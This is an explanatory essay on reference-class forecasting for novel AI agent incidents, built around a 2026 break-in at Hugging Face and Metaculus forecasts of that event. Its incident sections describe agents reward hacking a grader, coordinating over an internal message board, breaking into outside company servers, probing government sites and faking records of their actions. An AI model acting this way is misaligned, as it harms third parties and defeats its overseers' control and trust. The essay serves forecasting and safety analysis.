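# Choosing reference classes to forecast first-of-their-kind AI agent incidents

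## What a reference class is, and why new kinds of incident are hard to forecast

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an event is in a new case. The base rate is how often the event happened within that set, per case, per year or per unit of activity. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of a course on forecasting, gives the example of estimating in November 2021 how likely Joe Biden was to still be president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of the 58 terms up to then, so the base rate for finishing a term was about 84%. That figure uses no information specific to Biden. The method works well when there are many similar past cases.

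Reference class forecasting is difficult for AI agents because they are only a few years old and some of their failures have no direct precedent. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research organisation METR called for independent inquiries into such cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To estimate the probability of another such event, a forecaster has to use the record of other kinds of events, and the estimate depends heavily on which kinds they choose.

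### AI agents and agent incidents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an account. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but an agent can delete a file or send an email itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an agent's failure as the end of a chain of causes. In a prompt injection, for example, someone plants text in a web page or email, and the agent takes it for an instruction and sends private data to a stranger. The planted text is one cause, and the developer's weak filtering of inputs is another. Most agent failures have several such causes, which matters for judging how new a failure is.

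People disagree about which events count as incidents. Ezell and colleagues count events involving agents that directly or indirectly cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sorts the definitions in use into two groups. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, falls between the two because it requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* instead counts cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, and lists 44 of them.

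Two events catalogued in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) show how the choice of reference class affects a forecast. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues code the deletion as realised harm and the Copilot leak as a demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer. A forecaster who counts both as "incidents" will get a higher base rate than one who counts only the deletion, but that rate will cover demonstrated capabilities as well as realised harm.

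A fairly broad definition of an agent incident works best for forecasting. Here it means a harmful or unauthorised event that an agent's actions helped to cause, so an intrusion into another company's servers counts even if the owner cannot show a loss. An incident is the first of its kind if it fits a stated description that no earlier known event fits. A different description or a better search can turn up precedents.

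### The outside view and the inside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the modern case for reference classes in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US military's research agency. They distinguished singular information, which is about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is about similar cases. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, its author, style and plot are singular information, and how novels in general sell is distributional information. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. For example, a building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and planners who think through the details of their own project tend to miss this. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such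 projects usually take. Estimating from the details of the case became known as the inside view, and estimating from the record of similar cases as the outside view.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a forecasting mistake he made in the 1970s, when he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, everyone on the team wrote down how long the rest would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and the others had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. The story is poor evidence that outside views are accurate, because Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and Fox's figures came from memory. It is better evidence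 that people can overlook relevant information they already have, since Fox knew how other teams had fared and had still guessed about two years along with everyone else. Buehler et al. (1994) describe the same split in their research on the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own tasks will take. They report that people are fairly pessimistic about such predictions in general but optimistic about the task at hand.

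Kahneman and Tversky set out a way to combine the outside view with what is special about the case. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. Shown pairs of manuscripts, the editor would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, so 80% converts to a score of 0.6 on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1. The forecast then moves 60% of the way from the average to the editor's estimate, to 8,800 copies. If the editor had no skill, the forecast would stay at 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had tested the procedure systematically.

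They also raised an objection that applies to new kinds of incident. A forecast pulled toward the average will hardly ever predict an outcome beyond everything seen before. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. That reply is persuasive for novels, but less so when the exceptional outcome is what we want to forecast. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving a probability instead of a single predicted value. They can think a record-breaking loss unlikely this year and still put it at 3%, though they then need a basis for that number.

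Kahneman and Tversky doubted that a reference class could always be found. They called some problems "essentially unique", such as predicting when a cure for leukaemia would be found, and thought that experts facing them had only information about the particular case. Later in the same report, they offered a partial remedy, which is to forecast a different quantity. The costs of developing two novel products may have little in common, but the percentages by which such projects exceed their budgets can be compared. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), which applies their work to large projects, also acknowledges that choosing a class is harder when precedents are hard to find.

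### One case, many classes

Choosing a reference class is hard even with plenty of data. An aircraft about to leave the gate belongs to many classes, including all aircraft, all aircraft of its make, and all aircraft its airline has flown in the last ten years. Crashes are more frequent in some of these classes than in others, so the estimate of its chance of crashing depends on which class is used, and the data don't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

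The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in 1876. He observed that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. It is unclear whether to estimate that chance from statistics for fifty-year-old Englishmen or for people with tuberculosis. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

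Even in an easy case like the Biden question, the estimate depends on the reference class. Using all presidential terms gave an 84% chance that he would finish his term. Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the five terms that had ended by that point raises the figure to 49 out of 53, or 92%. Mortality tables for a 78-year-old man gave about 85%, counting only death as a reason for leaving office. Biden served out his term, but that is consistent with all three estimates, so it doesn't show which was best.

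Reichenbach's advice involves a trade-off, which Kahneman and Tversky illustrate with the example of forecasting a book's sales. The same author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there may be few of them, and the new one may sell outside their range. The class of all hardcover novels is large but very mixed. Books on the same topic might be the best compromise. For a first-of-its-kind incident, the narrowest class is empty by definition, so the forecaster has to use a broader one, with no statistics for deciding how much broader it should be.

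The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency. He found a version of the problem in accounts based on equally possible cases, logical support, physical tendencies and a person's degrees of belief. Some variants avoid it, but in his view only by leaving it unclear why anyone should act on a probability. Hájek thought that half of the problem dissolves once people treat every probability as conditional. The chance of a crash given the make of aircraft and the chance given the airline are then different quantities that do not contradict each other. He conceded that the other half remains, because somebody still has to decide which quantity to rely on. A forecaster who starts from a prior, meaning the probability distribution held before counting the data in hand, makes that decision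 when choosing the prior.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when a statistical system predicts many individual cases at once, purely statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small, though they cannot solve it for a single case. Forecasts of new kinds of agent incident are close to the single case, because there are few of them and each kind of incident has only one first occurrence.

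### Degrees of novelty

"Unprecedented" covers at least three situations, and a forecaster's prospects differ a good deal between them.

The easiest new incident to forecast is a known failure in a new setting, because there are earlier cases to count, even if only a few. In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup. The AI Incident Database lists the case on its *AI agent system users* page. The model and the victim were new, but this kind of failure had happened before. The Replit agent had destroyed a database a year earlier, and Ezell and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which an agent's unintended changes left a user's computer unusable.

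A new combination of known failures is harder to forecast. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system deployers* page has an example from the same month. During a cybersecurity evaluation that Anthropic ran with the firm Irregular, Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly reached a real company whose domain name matched that of a fictional target, and compromised its production infrastructure. Mistaken targets and software that can break into servers are both familiar, so the forecaster can look for a base rate for each. But multiplying those rates is risky because the two parts may share a cause, such as loose internet access, which can make both the mistake and the damage more likely.

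The third situation is a failure with no known component, and a clear example is hard to name. Kumar and colleagues mapped their records onto a list of ten risks for agents drawn up by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. All 451 records within the list's scope fitted at least one category. That suggests that most failures on record have familiar parts, though ten broad categories can also cover many new kinds of failure, and people more readily record what they already have a name for. The outside view is still of some help here. Kahneman's team could not have foreseen the divorces and illnesses that delayed its book, but earlier teams' completion times already included delays from their own surprises. A forecaster can therefore allow for unknown causes as long as the result, such as a delay or a financial loss, is of a kind that has a record.

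How a forecaster describes an event partly determines which of these situations they are in. An AI agent attacking a company because it shared a name with an invented target may never have happened before July 2026, but a security test had very probably hit the wrong company before then. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues describe a manager who was installing a standard warehouse software package that his company had already installed at nearly 1,000 other sites. He gave his project the highest possible score for uniqueness because nobody had yet used the package in the Czech Republic.

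The same researchers asked managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique each one was. For all 59 projects that scored seven or more out of ten, the researchers found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. This is weak evidence about how often agent incidents lack a precedent, because IT projects are common and the researchers themselves judged what was similar. But it does show that people can't rely on a feeling of novelty to tell them whether a precedent exists. A broader reference class can also be useful when the match is poor. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of decommissioning nuclear power plants before any other country had run such a programme. He proposed using the cost risks of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, assuming nuclear work would be riskier, so that the government could start collecting money and adjust later.

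Narrowing the description can also mislead, because the forecaster can end up defining the class by the outcome being forecast. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its author had put him in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". No member of that class had ever won, so the base rate was zero, and Trump's strong polling raised the estimate to 3%. A forecaster could make the same mistake with agents "of the latest generation, with all safeguards working", and find no past incidents. The forecaster therefore needs to fix the description before testing which classes fit it.

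### Exposure, hazard rate and near misses

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could occur, such as agent runs, reactor-years or miles driven. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the opportunity for harm to occur. The 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry don't include a measure of exposure, so growth in their number could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that people use more of them, or that more failures become known.

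A hazard rate is the rate, per unit of time or exposure, at which a forecaster expects an event that has not yet happened. If the number of agent runs doubles while the hazard per run stays the same, the chance of a first incident in the coming year rises.

A near miss is an event that had some of the causes of a serious incident but not its full consequences. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes it as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are most useful to a forecaster when the serious event has never been recorded, but the forecaster must still estimate how often whatever prevented the harm will fail.

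## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the forecasts made before it

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test case because forecasters had made numerical forecasts of such an event as early as 2024. Checking those forecasts takes some care because the date of the "first" such event depends on how one describes it. AI agents from OpenAI and Google had already got into outside systems, or tried to, weeks before July.

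### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had broken in. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left off safeguards that its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up on them.

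OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July, however, agents began leaving messages on an internal system, where other agents found them. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used this message board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

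The agents' main aim was to learn how ExploitGym graded them. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the automated grader to read their transcripts too, and to reject any flag they had obtained without using the intended weakness. They hoped other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face would show how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not actually check how they obtained a flag, so they could have passed with the flags they already had.

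The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and made its role public on 21 July.

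The attack spread quickly among the agents once it picked up on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined it. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. The size of the attack depended heavily on whether the agents could communicate, so a forecaster can't treat each agent run as an independent trial with a small chance of failure. If each of the 1,200 agents had a 1% chance of attacking, independent of the others, about 12 would have done so.

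These counts are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data also lack a small part of the agents' activity. OpenAI could redact the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Which event came first

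In July an OpenAI spokesperson called the break-in "an unprecedented incident" (Fortune, 2026). Several later disclosures concern events that preceded it.

Google's cases are the clearest challenge to that description. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. As in the test of Claude Opus 4.7, the firm Irregular had given the model a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. Irregular had also left internet access on by mistake. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google confirmed the cases only on 18 September. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three similar cases involving its Claude models.

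OpenAI's agents had also used Hugging Face accounts without permission before July. On 13 May an agent searched for a missing file using an access token that a Hugging Face user had left exposed. On 26 May other agents used six exposed tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July attack.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found further incidents in the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats. Their study, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published by the AI research lab Transluce, describes agents trying to hack three providers of public data. The agents had ordinary research tasks, such as looking up statistics, and tried hacking after normal requests failed. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues,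 2026) described two more failed attempts, against government bodies in the United States and Canada. The researchers link the attempts on Data USA and an Australian health institute to agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own, but do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Did the agents get in? | Public since | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Gemini attacks three companies during a test | Yes | September | Sabin |
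| 13 and 26 May | OpenAI's agents use exposed tokens of Hugging Face users | Yes, with the users' access rights | August | OpenAI |
| 25–26 May | Agents probe the University of New Mexico's digital library | No sign of it | September | Cable and colleagues |
| 28 May | Agents probe the public data site Data USA | No sign of it | September | Cable and colleagues |
| 28 May and 9 June | Agents probe Library and Archives Canada | Apparently not | September | Cable and colleagues |
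| 17 June | Agents probe a US Department of Education site | No | September | Cable and colleagues |
| 20–21 June | Agents probe the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Accounts differ | September | Cable and colleagues |
| 26 June | OpenAI's agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system | Yes | August | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | July | OpenAI |

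Accounts differ on how far the agents got in Australia. Cable and colleagues saw no successful attempt, but warn that the public records are incomplete. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a 48-hour study of public data about the Australian and other targets, found that agents had got into staging environments (test versions of a system). In their US and Canadian data, Cable and colleagues found no case in which agents obtained information that was not already public, even though CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) might suggest another successful intrusion in the United States.

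If the event is an AI agent gaining access to another organisation's systems without permission, it had happened by May. It may have happened early that month, because the timeline in Cable and colleagues' first study includes a hack of RubyGems, a site that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, starting on 5 May. If failed attempts to bypass access limits also count, the same study has evidence from 6 March and weaker evidence from November 2025. A still broader definition would include the agents' unauthorised messages on more than ten other websites, which Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) describes as falling short of hacking. July remains the earliest known date only for a narrower event, such as hundreds of supposedly isolated agents attacking a company together.

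Disclosure delays also affect case counts. A forecaster who counted publicly known events in mid-July would have found only one of the nine in the table.

### Three forecasts on Metaculus

Before the break-in, Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts, had at least three questions about AI systems gaining unauthorised access.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) had the shortest time frame. It concerned access to "another computer system" before 2025 and was open for forecasts only from 9 to 10 December 2024. Its 29 forecasters, who may have included bots, gave a 5% chance, with a range of 3% to 15%. Metaculus resolved it as "No".

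Metaculus had another version with the same wording and a deadline of 2033. In October 2024, a list of similar questions beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed* showed it at 95%. The prediction market Manifold copied the question and its background text in *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*. In that text, "independently" means without human guidance, so an attack that a person orders an AI to carry out would not count. The July break-in appears to meet the wording, since OpenAI reported it and no human directed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

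A later Metaculus question, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), opened in May 2025 and covered access to systems outside the AI's "designated environment". By early July 2025, the median forecast from its 14 forecasters was 10 July 2028. They gave a one-in-four chance that such access would happen before 30 January 2027 and the same chance that it would happen after 15 May 2030.

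These forecasts cover very different lengths of time. To compare them, we can convert each to a yearly probability by assuming a constant hazard rate, which means the event is equally likely in any two periods of the same length. The 5% forecast, with 22 days left until the deadline, implies a 95% chance that the event doesn't happen in 22 days. A year contains about 16.6 such periods, so the chance that it doesn't happen in a year is 0.95 to the power of 16.6, or about 43%. The chance that it does is about 57%.

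| Question | Forecast | Time left | Chance of a year without the event | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported before 2025 | 5% | 22 days | 0.95^(365/22) ≈ 0.427 | about 57% |
| Reported before 2033 | 95% | 8.2 years | 0.05^(1/8.2) ≈ 0.694 | about 31% |
| Date of access outside the environment | 50% by 10 July 2028 | 3.02 years | 0.5^(1/3.02) ≈ 0.795 | about 20% |

### Why the yearly figures differ

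The two questions differed only in their deadline, and people answered them about two months apart, so wording can't explain the gap between 57% and 31%. The December question's short window is a more likely cause. If the December forecasters had answered 2.2% instead of 5%, their forecast would also have converted to 31% a year. With about a day to answer, 29 people probably couldn't reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% one. Their range of 3% to 15% converts to a range of 40% to 93% a year.

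Forecasts close to certainty have a similar problem, because answers that all amount to "almost certainly by 2033" can imply quite different chances for any particular year. Another copy of the Metaculus list, from about a month earlier, shows the 2033 question at 91%, which converts to about 25% a year. The later figure of 95% converts to 31% a year, and 99% would have converted to 43%.

Small crowds add more noise. Only 14 people answered the date question, so a few newcomers could have shifted the median noticeably. The result also depends on how forecasts are combined. On the question about stolen intellectual property, the median of 63 forecasts was 5% but the mean was 10.1%, because some forecasters gave much higher probabilities than the rest.

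Wording probably does affect the date question, but the direction isn't obvious. The date question's title does not require anyone to report the event, which makes a "yes" easier. But "outside its designated environment" could exclude an agent that breaks into another machine within its own test network, even though such a break-in might count as access to "another computer system". Some cases would be hard to classify under either wording. The law firm Allens (2026) lists an AI model that diverted computing resources during its training to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. The model already had those resources, so it is unclear whether misusing them counts as gaining access.

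A stricter question shows how much wording can matter. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* had a forecast of 61% by the end of 2045, or less than 5% a year if about 20 years remained. The question counts only AI systems in real-world use, and only access to systems whose misuse could cause serious harm, such as power grid controls. The Hugging Face break-in might not count, even though the agents attacked a real company, because the model behind most of it was an internal prototype being tested.

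Assuming a constant hazard rate also distorts the comparison. The quartiles of the date question imply a yearly probability of about 17% up to January 2027, 25% from then until July 2028, and 31% from then until May 2030. The question's forecasters evidently expected the risk to grow, which makes sense if agents become more capable and people use more of them. A constant 20% is too high for the first year and too low for later ones.

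### Comparing the forecasts with what happened

The attack on Hugging Face began more than six months before the lower quartile of the forecasters' distribution for the date question. If their probability followed the 17% yearly rate up to that quartile, they gave the event about a 17% chance by 11 July 2026. Counting one of the May events instead would put the outcome even earlier in their distribution.

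That is some evidence that the forecast was too late, but one outcome can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, because about a quarter of events should fall before a well-calibrated forecaster's lower quartile. If a rival had given a 50% chance by the same date, the outcome would have been about three times as likely under the rival's forecast, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the rival by about three to one. Judging calibration requires many resolved questions. For example, it takes well over a hundred, by the usual statistical standards, to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time.

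Judging by this one event could also reward the wrong forecast. If we assume a constant rate, the before-2033 forecast implies a 47% chance by 11 July 2026, and the before-2025 forecast implies 74%. The 74% looks best in hindsight, but it depends heavily on the December forecasters' exact answer of 5%. An answer of 2% would have implied 41%. Metaculus resolved the before-2025 question as "No", as we would expect most of the time from a 5% forecast.

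The three forecasts concern nearly the same event, so they don't count as three separate tests. People also tend to look up old forecasts after something dramatic has happened, which makes them more likely to find forecasts that expected such events to come later. The 95% forecast is hard to fault on accuracy, but it would have done little to help a company decide how much to spend on containment in 2026.

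### Surprises and undated warnings

Cotra wrote afterwards that she had begun the investigation with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened, even though OpenAI had already made the break-in public. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several others. She had also doubted reports that agents were leaving notes for each other, and thought they had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. The investigators instead found large groups working together, with some agents risking failure on their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Agents had also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale fakes. The Metaculus question would have resolved "yes" for either this or a single agent guessing a password, so a correct forecast would have given little idea of the incident's size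 or form.

Cotra also made a new forecast that agents would probably be capable, within six months, of setting up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. This is an inside view, based on how much worse the July incident was than the cheating known half a year earlier. The forecast will be hard to check, because agents could have the capability without anyone seeing them use it.

Reward hacking, the mechanism behind the break-in, was familiar long before July. In reward hacking, an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's August post gives an example from about a decade earlier, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The research group Epoch AI describes an earlier case much closer to the July attack, in which a model with an impossible task tried to reach the infrastructure running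 its test. In its question, the MIT AI Risk Initiative quotes warnings that AI systems might disrupt network security, citing papers from 2021 and 2023.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the 2026 incidents to a list of signs that people are losing control of AI. The general type of event was predictable, as the title suggests, but the specific events were not. We can't score an undated warning, because it fits an event in 2026 as well as one in 2036. Such warnings are more useful for choosing a reference class. For instance, the earlier case that Epoch AI describes is a reason to look at tests in which agents face impossible tasks and have some route to other systems.

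OpenAI had more specific warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. By 5 July OpenAI had found that agents had taken over an internal system, and it took the system offline. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Anyone who knew of these warnings had good reason to expect trouble within weeks, but forecasters on Metaculus had no access to them.

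## Defining the event and finding classes that fit it

A forecaster should write down exactly what would count as the event before looking for reference classes. The wording can move the date of a "first" incident by months, as the 2026 break-ins showed. The reference class also has to count the same thing as the question. For example, a record of all intrusions can't directly give the rate of intrusions that cost more than $1 million.

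### Fixing the event

A workable definition covers who acted and on whose instruction, whether tests count, how much harm the event must cause, whether the deadline applies to the event or to its becoming public, and who decides. Published forecasting questions differ on all of these.

People who agree on the facts of a case can still disagree about whether it counts as an AI incident if a person told the AI what to do. At the end of 2024, Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, predicted that the first real AI safety incident would occur in 2025. A year later, in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) marked the prediction as wrong. Anthropic had by then reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to hack organisations autonomously, but Toews did not count this because people had set the goals. By contrast, Manifold's question *Will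 AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts a disaster that a person tells an AI to cause, as long as the person leaves the detailed planning to the AI.

Some cases fall in between, such as when an agent is told to attack but attacks a target it wasn't given. In one of Anthropic's 2026 tests, Claude had instructions to find a flag, and the prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Claude recognised in its reasoning that its plan would be an actual attack if it were on the real internet, but it concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

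That case also shows why the definition must cover tests. A rule that excludes everything that starts in a test would leave out the Hugging Face break-in and Gemini's attacks on three companies. A rule based on where the harm occurred is better because it includes those cases and still excludes an agent that breaks into a simulated target.

A harm threshold needs a rule on whether indirect losses count. A reader of *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, which compares forecasting questions, asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek became popular would qualify. If it did, a "$1 billion AI disaster" would already have happened without any AI system failing. The Manifold question with that threshold avoids this by counting only direct damage, and it values each death at $10 million.

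A question's deadline matters because companies can take months to disclose an incident. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* resolves yes only if an incident causes over $100 million in losses in 2026 and is publicly documented by 31 December. Google confirmed Gemini's May break-ins about four months later. With the same delay, an incident in September or later would miss the deadline, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance of prompt disclosure as well as the chance of the loss.

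Finally, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* let people bet on Toews's prediction and used his own verdict to settle it. One trader wrote that they would gladly have bet the probability down to 20% if the criteria had been stricter and someone else had been the judge. The market's probability, which was once 40%, was therefore partly a forecast of how Toews would rule.

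### How one clause changes the answer

The same trader later wrote a stricter set of questions on Manifold, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*. The table compares one of them, about a cybersecurity incident caused by a misaligned agent, with the MIT AI Risk Initiative question about access to restricted systems.

| | Manifold's 2025 list | MIT AI Risk Initiative | July 2026 break-in |
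|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent acted "maliciously and intentionally" on goals nobody intended | Nobody explicitly told the AI to break into those systems | OpenAI told agents to attack test programs, not Hugging Face |
| Setting | Damage done before anyone fixes the flaw | An AI system in real-world use; tests on simulated systems count only if an official body treats them as a genuine breach | A test that reached a real company |
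| Harm | Exposed data, access to protected systems or deletion of important data | Access to systems that could cause serious harm if misused, in an incident that officials call serious | Control of a server, stolen credentials and some internal data |
| Deadline | End of 2025 | End of 2045 | 11–13 July 2026 |
| Who decides | The person who wrote the list | The question's creator or moderators, using official findings | |

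If someone had reused the 2025 list for 2026, the break-in would easily have met the harm clause, because the agents got into protected systems. It would also have met the part about unintended goals, because OpenAI did not want its agents to find out how the grader worked. The answer would clearly be yes if not for the word "maliciously". That word makes the answer less clear because the agents knew the attack was outside their task, but they were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting to hurt Hugging Face.

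The Replit agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025 is a similar case. It counts as a cybersecurity incident on the list, but probably not as one caused by a misaligned agent, because nobody showed that the agent meant harm. A commenter objected that real incidents are never that clear-cut and that the result would reveal more about the person deciding than about AI. He suggested relying on public incident databases instead. The list's author replied that the standard was deliberately strict, to avoid deciding based on rumours.

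Prices on the list suggest that the strict clause mattered a lot. At one point in 2025, traders gave a 47% chance to a "serious" incident caused by a misaligned agent, meaning death, serious injury or a loss of over $100,000. They gave 46% to a cybersecurity incident with the same cause, even though exposing sensitive data, a much lower bar, would have been enough. The most likely explanation is that traders saw proof of malice as the main obstacle in both cases, though prices in small markets are noisy. They gave 70% to any incident involving prompt injection, which didn't require a malicious AI and could be as minor as getting someone banned from a public chat room.

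Intent is less of a problem under the MIT AI Risk Initiative's wording, which disqualifies an incident only if the agent was directly ordered to break into the system, not if it was given a broad instruction such as "improve our security". The question's clauses on setting and harm might still exclude the July break-in. A forecaster using this question must also estimate whether a government body will publicly call an incident serious.

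### Why a detailed story is less likely than its family

Adding a detail to the definition of an event either lowers the event's probability or leaves it unchanged. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an agent breaks into an outside company next year. Suppose also that half of such break-ins start in a test, 30% of those involve many agents working together, and 10% of those are attacks on a company that hosts AI models. The chance that a break-in happens next year and the first one has all three features is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.9%.

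This is easy to forget, because details make an event more believable by explaining how it could happen. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found that Manifold traders gave a 56% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people and 55% to one that kills at least 1,000. These figures can't both be right, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Few people had traded on either question. The 2025 list may contain a similar mistake. A cybersecurity incident caused by a misaligned agent stood at 46%, but one caused by "AI inference in production", meaning a model running in a live system, was only at 35%. An agent acting in a live system seems to be a case of the latter, unless traders read the phrase more narrowly.

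In 2025, a forecaster would have been right to give a tiny probability to agents using a message board to attack a model-hosting company in order to understand a grader. Unauthorised access by an agent was much more likely because it could also happen in many other ways. Detailed scenarios are still useful for finding causes, such as agents being able to communicate, but the probability should come from the broader class of events.

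The family of events can also be too broad. An AI agent is almost certain to do something unauthorised in any year, so forecasting that event would not help anyone decide what to do. The right breadth depends on the decision. An insurer mainly needs to know the size of the loss, whatever its cause, while a team designing a test network needs to know how agents might get out.

### Listing classes by their causes

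After defining the event, the second step is to list several classes it could belong to. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock gives the example of Greece leaving the euro, which seemed unique in 2015 because no country had ever left. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes him placing it among failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Each class covers a different part of what would have to happen for Greece to leave.

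A forecaster can list the causal features of the new event and look for past events that share them, because the cases that come to mind first often share only surface features. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice is an AI failure, but it doesn't spread or break into anything. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, may involve no AI and still have more in common with the July break-in.

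| Feature | Why it matters | July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | People have less time to react to a fast event | The main attack took three days |
| Self-spreading | One failure can turn into hundreds | The attack spread among agents that shared a message board |
| Coupling between systems | A failure in one system can reach others | An internal system connected agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart, and they had a route to the internet |
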